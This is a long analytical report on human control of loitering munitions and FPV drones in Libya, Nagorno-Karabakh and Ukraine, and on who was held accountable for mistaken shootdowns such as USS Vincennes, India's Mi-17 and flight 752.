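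### Should the soldier watching the video decide?

Hoffman favours letting commanders delegate approval to a qualified soldier, mainly because targets no longer stay still long enough for a request to go up the chain of command. He also argues that commanders already delegate this decision and may do so without the recipient meeting any standard, so a qualification would add a safeguard without giving anyone new powers.

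Infantry soldiers also decide for themselves when to fire a rifle, and a drone pilot often has a closer view than a rifleman does. But the drone can attack people well beyond the squad's sight, in places no squad member has been, and its warhead can kill bystanders whom a bullet would have missed.

According to an article in The Cove, armies that delegate strike decisions to pilots usually confuse three things: training to fly the drone, a qualification that shows the pilot meets a standard, and the authority to choose a target. Armies deliberately separated the observer who chooses the target from the crew that fires, so that a second trained person would check the target. With an FPV drone, one person under stress may choose the target and fire within seconds, looking at a poor image.

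His strongest evidence is a 2025 finding by United Nations monitors that FPV pilots in the war had struck people on bicycles, in buses and in ambulances, despite having them on camera. The UN thought some of these attacks might have been deliberate. This weakens the finding as an argument about training, because better training will not stop a pilot who means to kill civilians. The finding still shows that a clear view of the target is not a sufficient safeguard. A second person who must approve each attack could at least refuse or report it.

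Delegation may also save less time than its supporters hope. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who spent six months in a Ukrainian FPV team, wrote that arranging a strike could take more than 30 minutes. Hoffman, who cites him, says that time was spent coordinating with other friendly teams, for instance to keep their radio links from jamming each other, rather than getting approval. Letting pilots approve those strikes themselves would not have sped them up much.

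A compromise is to approve a particular target at a particular place before launch and require fresh approval for any other. Suppose a squad launches a drone at a parked armoured vehicle, finds the vehicle gone and sees a van nearby. The pilot would have to ask again or give up the attack, even with the battery running out. The Cove article recommends this for clearly defined targets such as vehicles and fortified positions, but warns that it fails in units where commanders reward aggression. Supply also matters, because the Marine Corps told units in 2025 to treat their Archers as consumables but would not replace any they used up, so a pilot who ditched one over a doubtful target left the squad one weapon short.

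The compromise suits a planned attack better than an ambush, in which a squad may have no time to ask permission. With a lawyer's advice, a commander could authorise the pilot in advance to attack people who are firing on the squad, and nobody else, without a further order. The squad would then need to practise applying the rule with its drone, including in situations where the rule forbids an attack.

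## Has human control of loitering munitions held up in combat?

Public evidence suggests that a person chose the target in several well-known attacks with loitering munitions, but it seldom proves this for a particular strike. Claims that a munition selected its target autonomously are about as hard to prove. Most of the evidence is from Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and much of it comes from governments and manufacturers, which have reasons to stress either human control or advanced software.

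### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a four-rotor attack drone made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. In March 2020 the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord began an offensive near Tripoli against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. The panel added that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, which it described as a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

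Several publications took this to mean that robots might have hunted people on their own for the first time. The panel's two paragraphs on the fighting support a weaker claim. Their use of "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a remotely piloted aircraft carried out any given attack. They describe how the weapons were programmed, but not whether an operator was connected during an attack. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), they do not give the number of Kargu-2 attacks or say for certain that the weapons killed anyone. Their mention of "significant casualties" seems to refer to Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems.

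*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case on a Red Cross website, reprints an article from The Verge that quotes two experts who read the passage differently. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel had heavily implied that software picked targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the Kargu-2 could be used that way, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He also pointed out that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, so it is hard to attribute casualties to one weapon.

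The panel's methods add to the doubt. War and the pandemic kept its members from travelling freely, so they worked mainly from testimony and social media, according to Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*. The article argues that they could hardly have known a drone was fully autonomous without equipment to intercept its radio signals. The panel also drew on confidential military sources for its overview of the fighting, and outsiders cannot judge how much those sources knew.

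Turkish officials denied the claim, though their accounts differed somewhat. STM's chief executive said that the drone was not capable of fully autonomous attacks, and that an operator must press a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the strike, the EurAsian Times reported. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field", but that Turkish forces never attack a target they have not fully identified (TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*).

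Anonymous Turkish military sources gave the most specific account, in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021). They confirmed that the Kargu-2 had been used in Libya several times. They said it flew by itself only as far as the target area and that operators on the ground then decided whether to strike. The sources had an obvious interest in saying this, but they also admitted using a weapon that the panel treated as a breach of the embargo.

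STM's advertising weakens its denial. Before the UN report, the company said the Kargu-2 had "both autonomous and manual modes", and a 2018 video promised that it could "autonomously fire-and-forget" at coordinates the user entered. Afterwards, STM said the drone's autonomy was limited to navigation. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed only the wording, not the drone. Even the old advertising is ambiguous, though, because a drone that flies to coordinates a soldier entered has not chosen its target.

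*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), offers a middle reading. If the drones only locked on to objects and tracked them by camera, they were closer to heat-seeking missiles than to killer robots. If they distinguished between kinds of target and carried out the whole attack, they would fit most definitions of an autonomous weapon. The evidence is strong that Turkish-made Kargu-2s flew in Libya, and fairly good that they had a mode that needed no link to an operator, but nobody has publicly shown that a drone in such a mode killed a person.

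A less famous entry in the same UN report may be better evidence of an autonomous weapon in Libya. The panel listed an Israeli-made Harpy, which it identified on 6 April 2020, among the arms supplied to the government side. A standard Harpy finds and attacks radars by itself, so knowing the model is mostly enough to tell that the weapon, rather than an operator, selects the target. But the panel's list gives no supplier for the Harpy and does not show whether anyone launched it or what it was launched at.

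### Harop munitions over Nagorno-Karabakh

In April 2016, during fighting between Armenia and Azerbaijan, a Harop hit a bus carrying Armenian soldiers and killed seven people, according to Armenia's defence ministry. The weapon can either home on radio and radar emissions or take commands from a remote pilot (Fox News, *Suicide drone reportedly used during skirmishes between Azerbaijan and Armenia*). A bus does not normally emit radar signals, so an operator probably chose to attack it and guided the munition by camera.

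Azerbaijan used loitering munitions on a larger scale in the six-week war of autumn 2020. Bode and Watts report that it had bought an estimated 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers. They expect that drones and loitering munitions caused some of the roughly 4,000 Armenian military deaths, but there is no reliable count of deaths by weapon. Open-source researchers identified many destroyed tanks, launchers and radars but could not tell which munition had hit each one.

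During that war, Azerbaijan reportedly converted old Antonov An-2 biplanes to remote control and flew them towards Armenian air defences as bait. When the crews switched on their radars to track the biplanes, Harops homed in on the signals. If this account is right, the Azerbaijani planners made a real decision in advance by choosing the area and a kind of target that is hard to confuse with anything civilian, and the Armenian crews in effect singled out the individual radar by turning it on.

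It is still unclear whether an operator also confirmed each radar on video. Israel Aerospace Industries says the Harop has a human in the loop, while The War Zone's *The Sound of This Nighttime Suicide Drone Strike Is Absolutely Terrifying* describes it as able to work either autonomously or under an operator's control. Footage from October 2020 appears to show a Harop destroying a radar from an S-300 missile system, but either an operator steering by camera or a seeker following the radar's signal could have produced that result.

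On 13 October 2020, during the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, a drone came down near the fighting in Ardebil province, north-western Iran. An Armenian information centre identified it as a Harop that had crossed from Azerbaijan, and said it had crashed or that Iranian forces had shot it down (Israel Hayom's *Israeli-made kamikaze drone crashes in Iran* (2020)). The identification needs some caution because the source was Armenian. If it is right, a munition left the war zone and entered a third country. The operator may have steered it there, lost contact with it or set the wrong search area, and these would be different failures of control.

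### Jamming and automatic guidance in Ukraine

Drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to CSIS, and Ukraine alone uses hundreds of thousands of them a month. Most depend on a continuous radio link. When jamming, hills or distance cut it, many drones crash or drift off course, which gives both armies a reason to let software steer the last part of the flight. AeroVironment's chief executive had earlier said that more autonomy would minimise the effect of electronic countermeasures on its munitions.

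In May 2022 the analyst Gregory Allen judged that Russia had probably not used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine, but that this could change. By April 2023 Bode and Watts thought that many loitering munitions had a "latent capability" to find and strike targets on their own, although most makers still required a person's approval. By mid-2026 CSIS described automatic target recognition and navigation aids as routine in Ukraine.

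The reported cases differ in who made the last choice:

| Reported case | Source of the report | Who chose the target, if the report is right |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition software and navigation aids, routine by 2026 | CSIS | A commander decides, with help from software |
| Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 | Just Security | Operators selected groups of aircraft, and software could pick within a group after the signal was lost |
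| Drones launched from larger carrier drones, May 2025 | Ukraine's digital ministry, as relayed in The Cove | Software, after the carrier's crew released the drones |
| Russia's V2U, deployed in February 2025 | Ukrainian intelligence, as relayed by Just Security | Software, reportedly with no operator involved |

The first two rows are consistent with a person still deciding. The last two are not, if the reports are accurate, but both claims come from interested parties. Ukrainian intelligence has reason to present Russian weapons as dangerous, and Ukraine's digital ministry has reason to present its own as advanced. CSIS is inconsistent about the V2U. It writes that no one has fielded complete autonomy aboard a drone, but near the end of the same paper, where it urges the United States to move faster, it writes that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". The V2U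 can probably choose targets, but how often Russian units let it do so is unproven.

Official statements do not show how human control works in practice either. When the Ukrainian ministry confirmed the capability and its use in combat, it did not state a rule on who must approve a strike.

UN monitors found in 2025 that pilots had struck buses and ambulances they could see on camera. These attacks, among the worst recorded in this war, did not depend on autonomy, so an army could keep a person in every decision and still attack civilians.

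### Choices made before the munition flies

A person may also lose influence over an attack before launch. According to CSIS, Ukraine's battle management software, Delta, combines feeds from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors, checks for friendly forces and adds AI analysis to live video. A pilot who receives a target from such a system may confirm it on the drone's camera but did not choose it. The value of that confirmation depends on what the pilot can see that the software did not use.

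Just Security writes that the 2026 war with Iran shows AI already automating or advising on steps before and after a weapon is aimed and fired. That is evidence about the software used around weapons, and it does not establish how anyone controlled a loitering munition in that war. Even an operator who approved every munition by hand could be working through a list that software had drawn up.

### Does the software carry out the operator's choice?

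Supporters of automatic terminal guidance argue that it carries out a decision the operator has already made. The operator has identified a vehicle, and the software keeps the munition pointed at it when the video breaks up. Without the software, a live warhead may come down somewhere nobody chose, so automation can make an attack match the operator's intention more closely. Soldiers have long accepted missiles that steer themselves after launch.

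The Red Cross gave a useful test in a 2021 statement, which Rešlová also reprints. It said that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, or the precise time and place of the attack. An operator who picks out a truck two hundred metres ahead of the munition has chosen all three, with the time known to within a few seconds, whereas a crew that sends out a weapon to look for trucks has chosen none of them precisely.

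How well human control holds up depends a lot on how long the software flies the munition alone. For example, in each second of an approach at 100 kilometres an hour, the munition would cover about 28 metres and a bystander could run 4 metres.

| Distance at which the link fails | Time without an operator | How far a bystander could run |
|---|---|---|
| 200 metres | 7 seconds | 29 metres |
| 500 metres | 18 seconds | 72 metres |
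| 2 kilometres | 72 seconds | 288 metres |

If the operator locks on when the munition is 200 metres from the target, the scene at impact will usually still resemble the one they approved. If they lock on at two kilometres, their approval is more than a minute old by impact, and the target could have driven into a village. The operator may also never have seen the target properly. The US Army required only that operators of its small loitering munition be able to recognise a person by day at 250 metres, with a goal of 500. Through a similar camera, a target two kilometres away may appear as only a few pixels.

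Critics add that software can lose the chosen target and lock onto another. If, to use invented numbers, 100,000 attacks a month used terminal guidance and the tracker jumped to a neighbouring object once in 200 attacks, 500 attacks a month would be aimed at something no person selected. A crew that flew 40 such attacks a month would meet the fault once in five months on average, and might not notice it because the link would already be down. UNIDIR expects drones with advanced autonomous features to fail constantly in complex surroundings, which would make the real rate far higher than one in 200, but it offers no measurements.

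Critics also worry that the operator's choice can become a formality. The software may at first only track a target that a person selected, then suggest targets, and later look for a replacement if the first one disappears. Each function can be added in an update to the same drone, and the crew's routine may barely change.

The military case is convincing for the last few seconds of an attack on a vehicle that the operator has clearly identified, particularly if the munition aborts when it loses the match. The case is weaker when the munition locks on from far away, and it fails if the munition is allowed to select another target. Spiderweb falls between these cases because bombers parked on a military airfield are similar targets, so an operator who chooses the group has largely chosen each one. A government that says only the terminal phase is automatic should therefore say how long that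 phase lasts and what the munition does if it loses its target.

An operator can keep control of a drone despite radio jamming if the drone trails a thin optical fibre that carries its video and commands. The length of the fibre limits the drone's range, but where a fibre-guided drone is suitable, an army has less reason to let software control the last kilometre of flight.

### Why video and wreckage rarely settle the question

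Kallenborn explained the difficulty in the Verge article: "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." The difference is in the programming, so a witness on the ground who sees a drone arrive and explode can't tell which mode it was in.

Video from a loitering munition provides limited evidence of human control. If the picture continues until impact, the video link was working and a person could have watched, but the footage does not show whether anyone was watching, whether the command link worked or whether a person had picked the target. A box around a vehicle shows that software was tracking it, but a person may have placed the box. If the picture cuts out early, a hill near the target may have blocked the signal, and the munition may still have been flying towards something an operator had selected.

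Published clips are also selective. During the 2020 war, Azerbaijan's defence ministry posted footage daily, and the strikes were celebrated on big screens in Baku. Aborted attacks make less dramatic footage, and a ministry has a reason to withhold recordings of attacks on the wrong target. Counting aborts or mistakes in such footage would therefore underestimate both, even if human control worked well.

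Wreckage can usually show which weapon was used. An Azerbaijani presidential adviser, Hikmet Hajiyev, posted photographs of a wrecked drone, and readers replied that it looked like a Harop, a type that Azerbaijan used and Armenia did not, the US broadcaster VOA reported. But wreckage may not show who used the weapon. In 2020 a photograph from Libya showed the dismantled body of a Polish-made Warmate, and its manufacturer confirmed the type, but it is unknown which force had it. Wreckage shows the firing mode even less often. UNIDIR warns that examining a weapon's insides will not always show what it can do, and a working memory chip would have to survive the warhead's explosion.

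Intercepted radio traffic, which Theatrum Belli noted was missing in the Libyan case, would help show whether an operator was controlling the munition. Steady commands up to the last second would suggest that someone was steering. No commands would be consistent with an autonomous attack, but also with an ordinary munition pursuing a target the operator had already chosen.

### What records would settle it?

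The operator's control station is the most promising source, because it survives the attack. An investigator would need:

1. The picture on the operator's screen at the moment of selection, and a record of whether a person or the software drew the box.
2. The name of whoever approved the attack, and the order that gave that person the authority.
3. The mode, the software version and any limits on time and area that the crew had set.
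4. The times at which video and commands stopped, and any abort command that the operator sent.
5. The position of the impact, with film from another drone if one was watching.

By comparing the first and fifth records, the investigator could detect a jump to another target, which neither record would show alone. For a long-range attack, the investigator could also check whether the picture was clear enough for anyone to recognise what the operator approved. To explain why the tracker failed, the investigator would also need the munition's own data, which it could send back until the link broke.

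Armed forces have good reason not to publish such files, since an enemy could use them to learn how to jam or deceive a munition. They could still release totals: how many munitions they launched, how many lost contact before impact, how many attacks operators aborted, and how often a munition hit something other than the selected target. These figures would be more informative than an assurance that a person is always in the loop. For example, if lost contacts rose and accuracy did not fall, that would suggest the software was completing more of the attacks on its own.

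People may also suspect an army of editing its own records. To address this, the army could compute a digital fingerprint of each file soon after the attack and deposit it with an outside body. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing about the file's contents but no longer matches if anyone changes the file. It cannot prove that the original entry was honest, but it would expose a unit that rewrote the record after journalists found the attack site.

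## Who has answered for mistaken engagements?

Military courts have convicted service members over Iran's shootdown of flight 752 and India's mistaken shootdown of a helicopter in 2019. Nobody is known to have faced a court-martial over the shootdowns by USS Vincennes, by Patriot batteries in 2003 or by USS Gettysburg. Those American cases ended in investigations, repairs and new training, and in payments to the families of passengers on the Iranian airliner that Vincennes shot down.

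### What can follow a mistaken shot

Someone who attacks the wrong target by honest mistake has usually not committed a war crime, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge. Prosecutors therefore rely on charges such as manslaughter, negligence or disobeying an order, which they may bring before a civilian court or a court-martial (a military criminal trial). In US forces, Article 92 of the military's criminal code covers both breaking a regulation and neglecting a duty, and simple negligence can be enough to convict someone of neglecting a duty.

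Administrative discipline, such as a reprimand or removal from command, needs less proof than a criminal conviction and often stays private. A government can also pay victims without admitting fault. State responsibility is a legal finding that one country has wronged another. A country is responsible for its troops even when they disobey orders. Sometimes the only result is reform of equipment, training or rules.

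The wording of the rules affects which of these is possible. Prosecutors would struggle to base a charge on the general duty in Directive 3000.09 to act "with appropriate care". An order that requires a specific officer to make a specific check is much easier to enforce.

### The American cases

Rear Admiral Fogarty's inquiry into USS Vincennes proposed a mild letter of censure for one officer, who had coordinated the air defence, but Fogarty's superiors dropped the proposal. The Navy later gave Captain Rogers the Legion of Merit for his command of the ship.

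Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranian victims. Families received $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not. The United States did not accept legal responsibility, and the court never ruled on it.

Relatives also sued the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in 1992, reasoning that in combat the armed forces owe no legal duty of care to the people they fire on, even if they fire by mistake, and that the makers of their weapons must have the same protection. This reasoning would cover most software faults in an air defence system used in battle, so American courts are unlikely to hold a designer responsible.

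No Patriot soldier is publicly known to have been court-martialled over the 2003 shootdowns. Central Command found that soldiers had violated launch procedures before Lieutenant White's death, which gave a possible basis for discipline. The case for discipline over the Tornado shootdown was weaker because the rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence.

Investigators blamed the captain of USS Gettysburg for his decision to fire. U.S. Fleet Forces Command announced "appropriate accountability actions" for four incidents during the carrier's deployment, without saying what they were. The only personal consequence it described was the removal of the carrier's captain after a collision with a merchant ship. The Navy may have privately reprimanded Gettysburg's officers, but outsiders cannot tell whether the finding led to any punishment.

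In 1994 two US F-15 pilots mistakenly shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The Air Force charged one pilot and several officers aboard a radar aircraft, but only Captain Jim Wang, who had supervised the aircraft's controllers, went to trial. A court-martial acquitted him in 1995. The Air Force later barred several of those involved from flying duties for three years.

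### India's own helicopter

The Indian Air Force's case shows in unusual detail how written procedures can lead to a conviction, and how long that can take. On 27 February 2019, a day after India bombed a target at Balakot in Pakistan, Pakistani jets struck back, and air bases in Kashmir were on high alert. An Mi-17 transport helicopter took off from Srinagar and crashed in Budgam district within ten minutes, while the air battle was more than 100 kilometres away, according to Firstpost (2019). An Indian Air Force SPYDER, an Israeli-made surface-to-air missile system defending the area, had hit it. All six airmen aboard and a civilian on the ground died.

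Group Captain Suman Roy Chowdhury, whose rank was equal to an army colonel's, was the station's chief operations officer. That morning he was also the Terminal Weapon Director, the officer who cleared the missile launch. At 10:10 he assigned an incoming object 23 kilometres from the base to the missile unit, and the missile hit it at 10:14, Thakur reported in *Group Capt dismissed for attack on own copter, day after Balakot strike*. The mission commander of the missile squadron's control unit was to carry out the engagement.

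Chowdhury had less than four minutes to reconsider, because the four minutes included the missile's flight. But the helicopter had left his own station only minutes earlier, and someone in the control tower could presumably have told him so.

The case then passed through these stages:

| Date | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Air force court of inquiry | Blamed several officers |
| October 2019 | Air force decision on discipline | Two officers to face court-martial, four to face administrative action |
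| September 2020 | Armed Forces Tribunal, which hears military legal disputes | Suspended the disciplinary action |
| May 2021 | Same tribunal | Upheld the inquiry |
| February 2022 | Court-martial opened at Chandigarh | Chowdhury and the senior air traffic control officer stood trial |
| March 2022 | Chowdhury's petition to the tribunal | Asked it to quash the trial |
| March 2023 | Punjab and Haryana High Court | Let the court-martial announce its findings but not put them into effect |
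| 10 April 2023 | Court-martial verdict | Ordered Chowdhury's dismissal and reprimanded the other officer |

The court of inquiry was an internal investigation, not a trial. According to Scroll.in's *J&K*, it found that the two officers had not made sure the area was clear of friendly aircraft. The four officers who faced only administrative action were two air commodores, who outranked Chowdhury, and two flight lieutenants, who were junior to him. The air chief, R.K.S. Bhadauria, publicly called the shootdown a "big mistake".

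Most of the legal fight was over the air force's investigation. Chowdhury and the air traffic officer, Wing Commander Shyam Naithani, argued that the inquiry's terms broke air force orders because no technical expert took part, Mohan reported in *Srinagar copter fratricide*. The tribunal first suspended the case because the inquiry had not complied with various legal provisions. According to The Tribune, it decided eight months later that the proper authority had convened the inquiry correctly and that the process "remains curable". It also told the air force to follow the rules of natural justice, which require fair treatment of the accused.

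Chowdhury argued at his court-martial that violations of his rights before the trial left the court without jurisdiction. According to his petition to the tribunal, described in Mohan's *Gp Capt SR Chowdhury moves AFT for quashing trial by GCM*, the court rejected this argument without giving reasons.

The charges came from three sections of the Air Force Act of 1950, which cover disobeying lawful orders, endangering life or aircraft, and violating good order and discipline. The court found Chowdhury guilty on five of nine charges. Three of its findings are public:

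1. He let the helicopter take off with its identification transponder switched off. An order from Air Headquarters dated 14 July 2017 required all aircraft north of 32 degrees latitude to keep theirs on.
2. He assigned the helicopter to the missile unit as a target.
3. He did not keep track of the friendly helicopter's position, a duty that the standard operating procedures gave to the Terminal Weapon Director.

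The first finding concerns events before anyone saw a threat on the radar. ThePrint's *Military Court orders dismissal of IAF officer for shooting down own chopper* cites sources who said the officer would have recognised the helicopter if its transponder had been on. That may be true, but the third finding matters more as a safeguard, because the duty to follow friendly aircraft by other means still applies when a transponder fails without warning, as the Tornado's did.

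The court acquitted Naithani of four charges and gave him a severe reprimand on a fifth. It convicted Chowdhury, the officer whom the procedures made responsible, but his dismissal did not take effect because it needed the air chief's confirmation. Officials told The Hindu that they would send the air chief the verdict only after the High Court had disposed of the case. Chowdhury therefore still held his commission when these reports appeared in April 2023, more than four years after the shootdown. No later decision by the High Court or the air chief appears to be public.

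An editorial in The Tribune described the delay as "inordinate" and called for exemplary punishment without long court battles. It noted that the air force had sacked three officers in 2022 over the accidental firing of a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The air force acted faster in that case, but an officer facing dismissal over seven deaths has good reason to contest the evidence, and a more careful inquiry might have left him less to challenge in court.

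### Iran's trial and the claims of other states

In April 2023, an Iranian military court sentenced ten members of the armed forces over the downing of flight 752. The commander of the launcher received ten years in prison for firing without clearance, and the other nine received between one and three years. No one is known to have been held responsible for keeping Tehran's airspace open to airliners that night, a decision that far more senior people controlled. Many of the victims' families rejected the trial as a sham, and it is unclear how much of their sentences the ten have served.

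Iran also offered 150,000 dollars for each victim. In July 2023, Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain, which had all lost citizens or residents, sued Iran at the International Court of Justice under the Montreal Convention of 1971, a treaty on crimes against civil aviation. They argue that Iran failed to prevent the attack and then failed to investigate and prosecute it fairly, so the case also covers the quality of Iran's own trial.

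The four states started separate proceedings at the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel. The agency's council rejected Iran's objection to its jurisdiction in March 2025, and Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice the next month. Neither body had decided by then whether Iran was responsible.

Unlike the Iranian court, an Ontario judge found in 2021 that the missile launches were intentional and amounted to terrorism, and later awarded 107 million Canadian dollars to relatives of six victims. Iran took no part in the case, so nobody contested the evidence, and the families will struggle to collect the money. In 2024 another Ontario judge ruled that the airline had not shown it was free of negligence in letting the flight leave, which removed the cap on the compensation it might have to pay.

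### Who took the blame, and under which rule?

| Case | Operator or crew | Commander | Designer | State | Written rule behind the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Inquiry found misread data, but nobody faced punishment | Inquiry cleared the captain | Court rejected the lawsuit | Paid without accepting responsibility | None against individuals, while Iran relied on aviation treaties |
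| Patriot, 2003 | Launch procedures violated in one case, with no public punishment | None publicly punished | Criticism from the Army's board, but no known proceedings | No known ruling | Unpublished launch procedures |
| Mi-17, 2019 | Two flight lieutenants faced administrative action, though their tasks are not public | Operations officer convicted, air commodores faced administrative action | None | No known ruling | Transponder order of 2017 and the weapon director's procedures |
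| Flight 752, 2020 | Launcher's commander jailed | Others received shorter terms | None | Four states have sued | Ban on firing without clearance, and the Montreal Convention |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Faulted for missing required steps | Captain faulted, penalty not public | None, though the Navy is paying for repairs | Does not arise, since the jets were American | Navy standards for judging a captain's decision |

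Knowing which commander ordered an engagement does not guarantee that he will face consequences. The clearest example in the table is the 1988 shootdown, where the inquiry cleared the commander even though everyone knew he had ordered the shot.

### Does the blame fall on the lowest operator?

A common worry about automated weapons is that the operator will be blamed for faults that others built in. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

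Flight 752 fits this description best, because the man at the launcher received the longest sentence while the people who left the airspace open apparently received none. But he had broken a clear rule and his own crew had misaligned the launcher, so he was not a scapegoat for a machine. The Indian case does not fit well, because the heaviest sentence went to Chowdhury, a senior officer who directed the defence from the station. The same court reprimanded Naithani, who was one rank below him, and the two flight lieutenants faced only administrative action. The two air commodores who outranked Chowdhury also faced only administrative action, so the blame fell mainly on the middle of the hierarchy.

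In the American cases, usually no individual was publicly punished. Armed forces can argue that crews who expect prison for an honest mistake may hide faults or hesitate when a real missile arrives, and that investigators learn more from witnesses who are not afraid of a trial. This defence is weaker when lesser discipline is also kept private, because outsiders then have to trust that the service holds its people accountable.

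India and Iran may have held trials mainly because of public pressure, rather than because their rules were precise. Both shootdowns killed many of the country's own people and caused anger at home, whereas the victims on flight 655 were foreigners to the country that fired, and nobody died in the Gettysburg incident. There are too few cases to separate the effect of a clear rule from the effect of public pressure. But the rules do seem to have determined what the charges could be. Chowdhury's judges did not have to define good judgement, because the procedures required him to keep track of the helicopter.

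Neither prosecution is known to have involved a system that launched automatically unless someone stopped it. If a Patriot battery in automatic mode shot down a friendly jet, a prosecutor would want to know who was allowed to choose that mode and under what conditions, and that isn't in the Army's published rules. It would probably be easier to charge the crew for failing to veto the shot, and Elish's worry would then become serious.

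### Loitering munitions

No comparable trial or public disciplinary case over a mistaken loitering munition strike could be found. The closest case concerned an alleged deliberate strike. Israeli press reports in 2017 claimed that staff of Aeronautics, the maker of the Orbiter 1K, had flown one at an Armenian position during a demonstration for Azerbaijan. The company denied it. In December 2021 Israeli prosecutors announced that they planned to charge the company and several employees, subject to a hearing, with offences including fraud and breaking export controls. These offences concern Israel's control over its arms trade rather than harm to the soldiers at the position.

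The response to a mistaken drone strike in Kabul suggests how the United States might treat a mistaken attack with a loitering munition. In August 2021, US forces mistook an aid worker for a bomber and fired a missile from a remotely piloted aircraft, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted the error within weeks but punished nobody because it found no violation of law. Reporters had quickly identified the victims and used security camera footage to reconstruct the aid worker's day. Few loitering munition strikes take place where reporters can do that, and a family that proved its relative was a civilian would still need to show what the operator saw.
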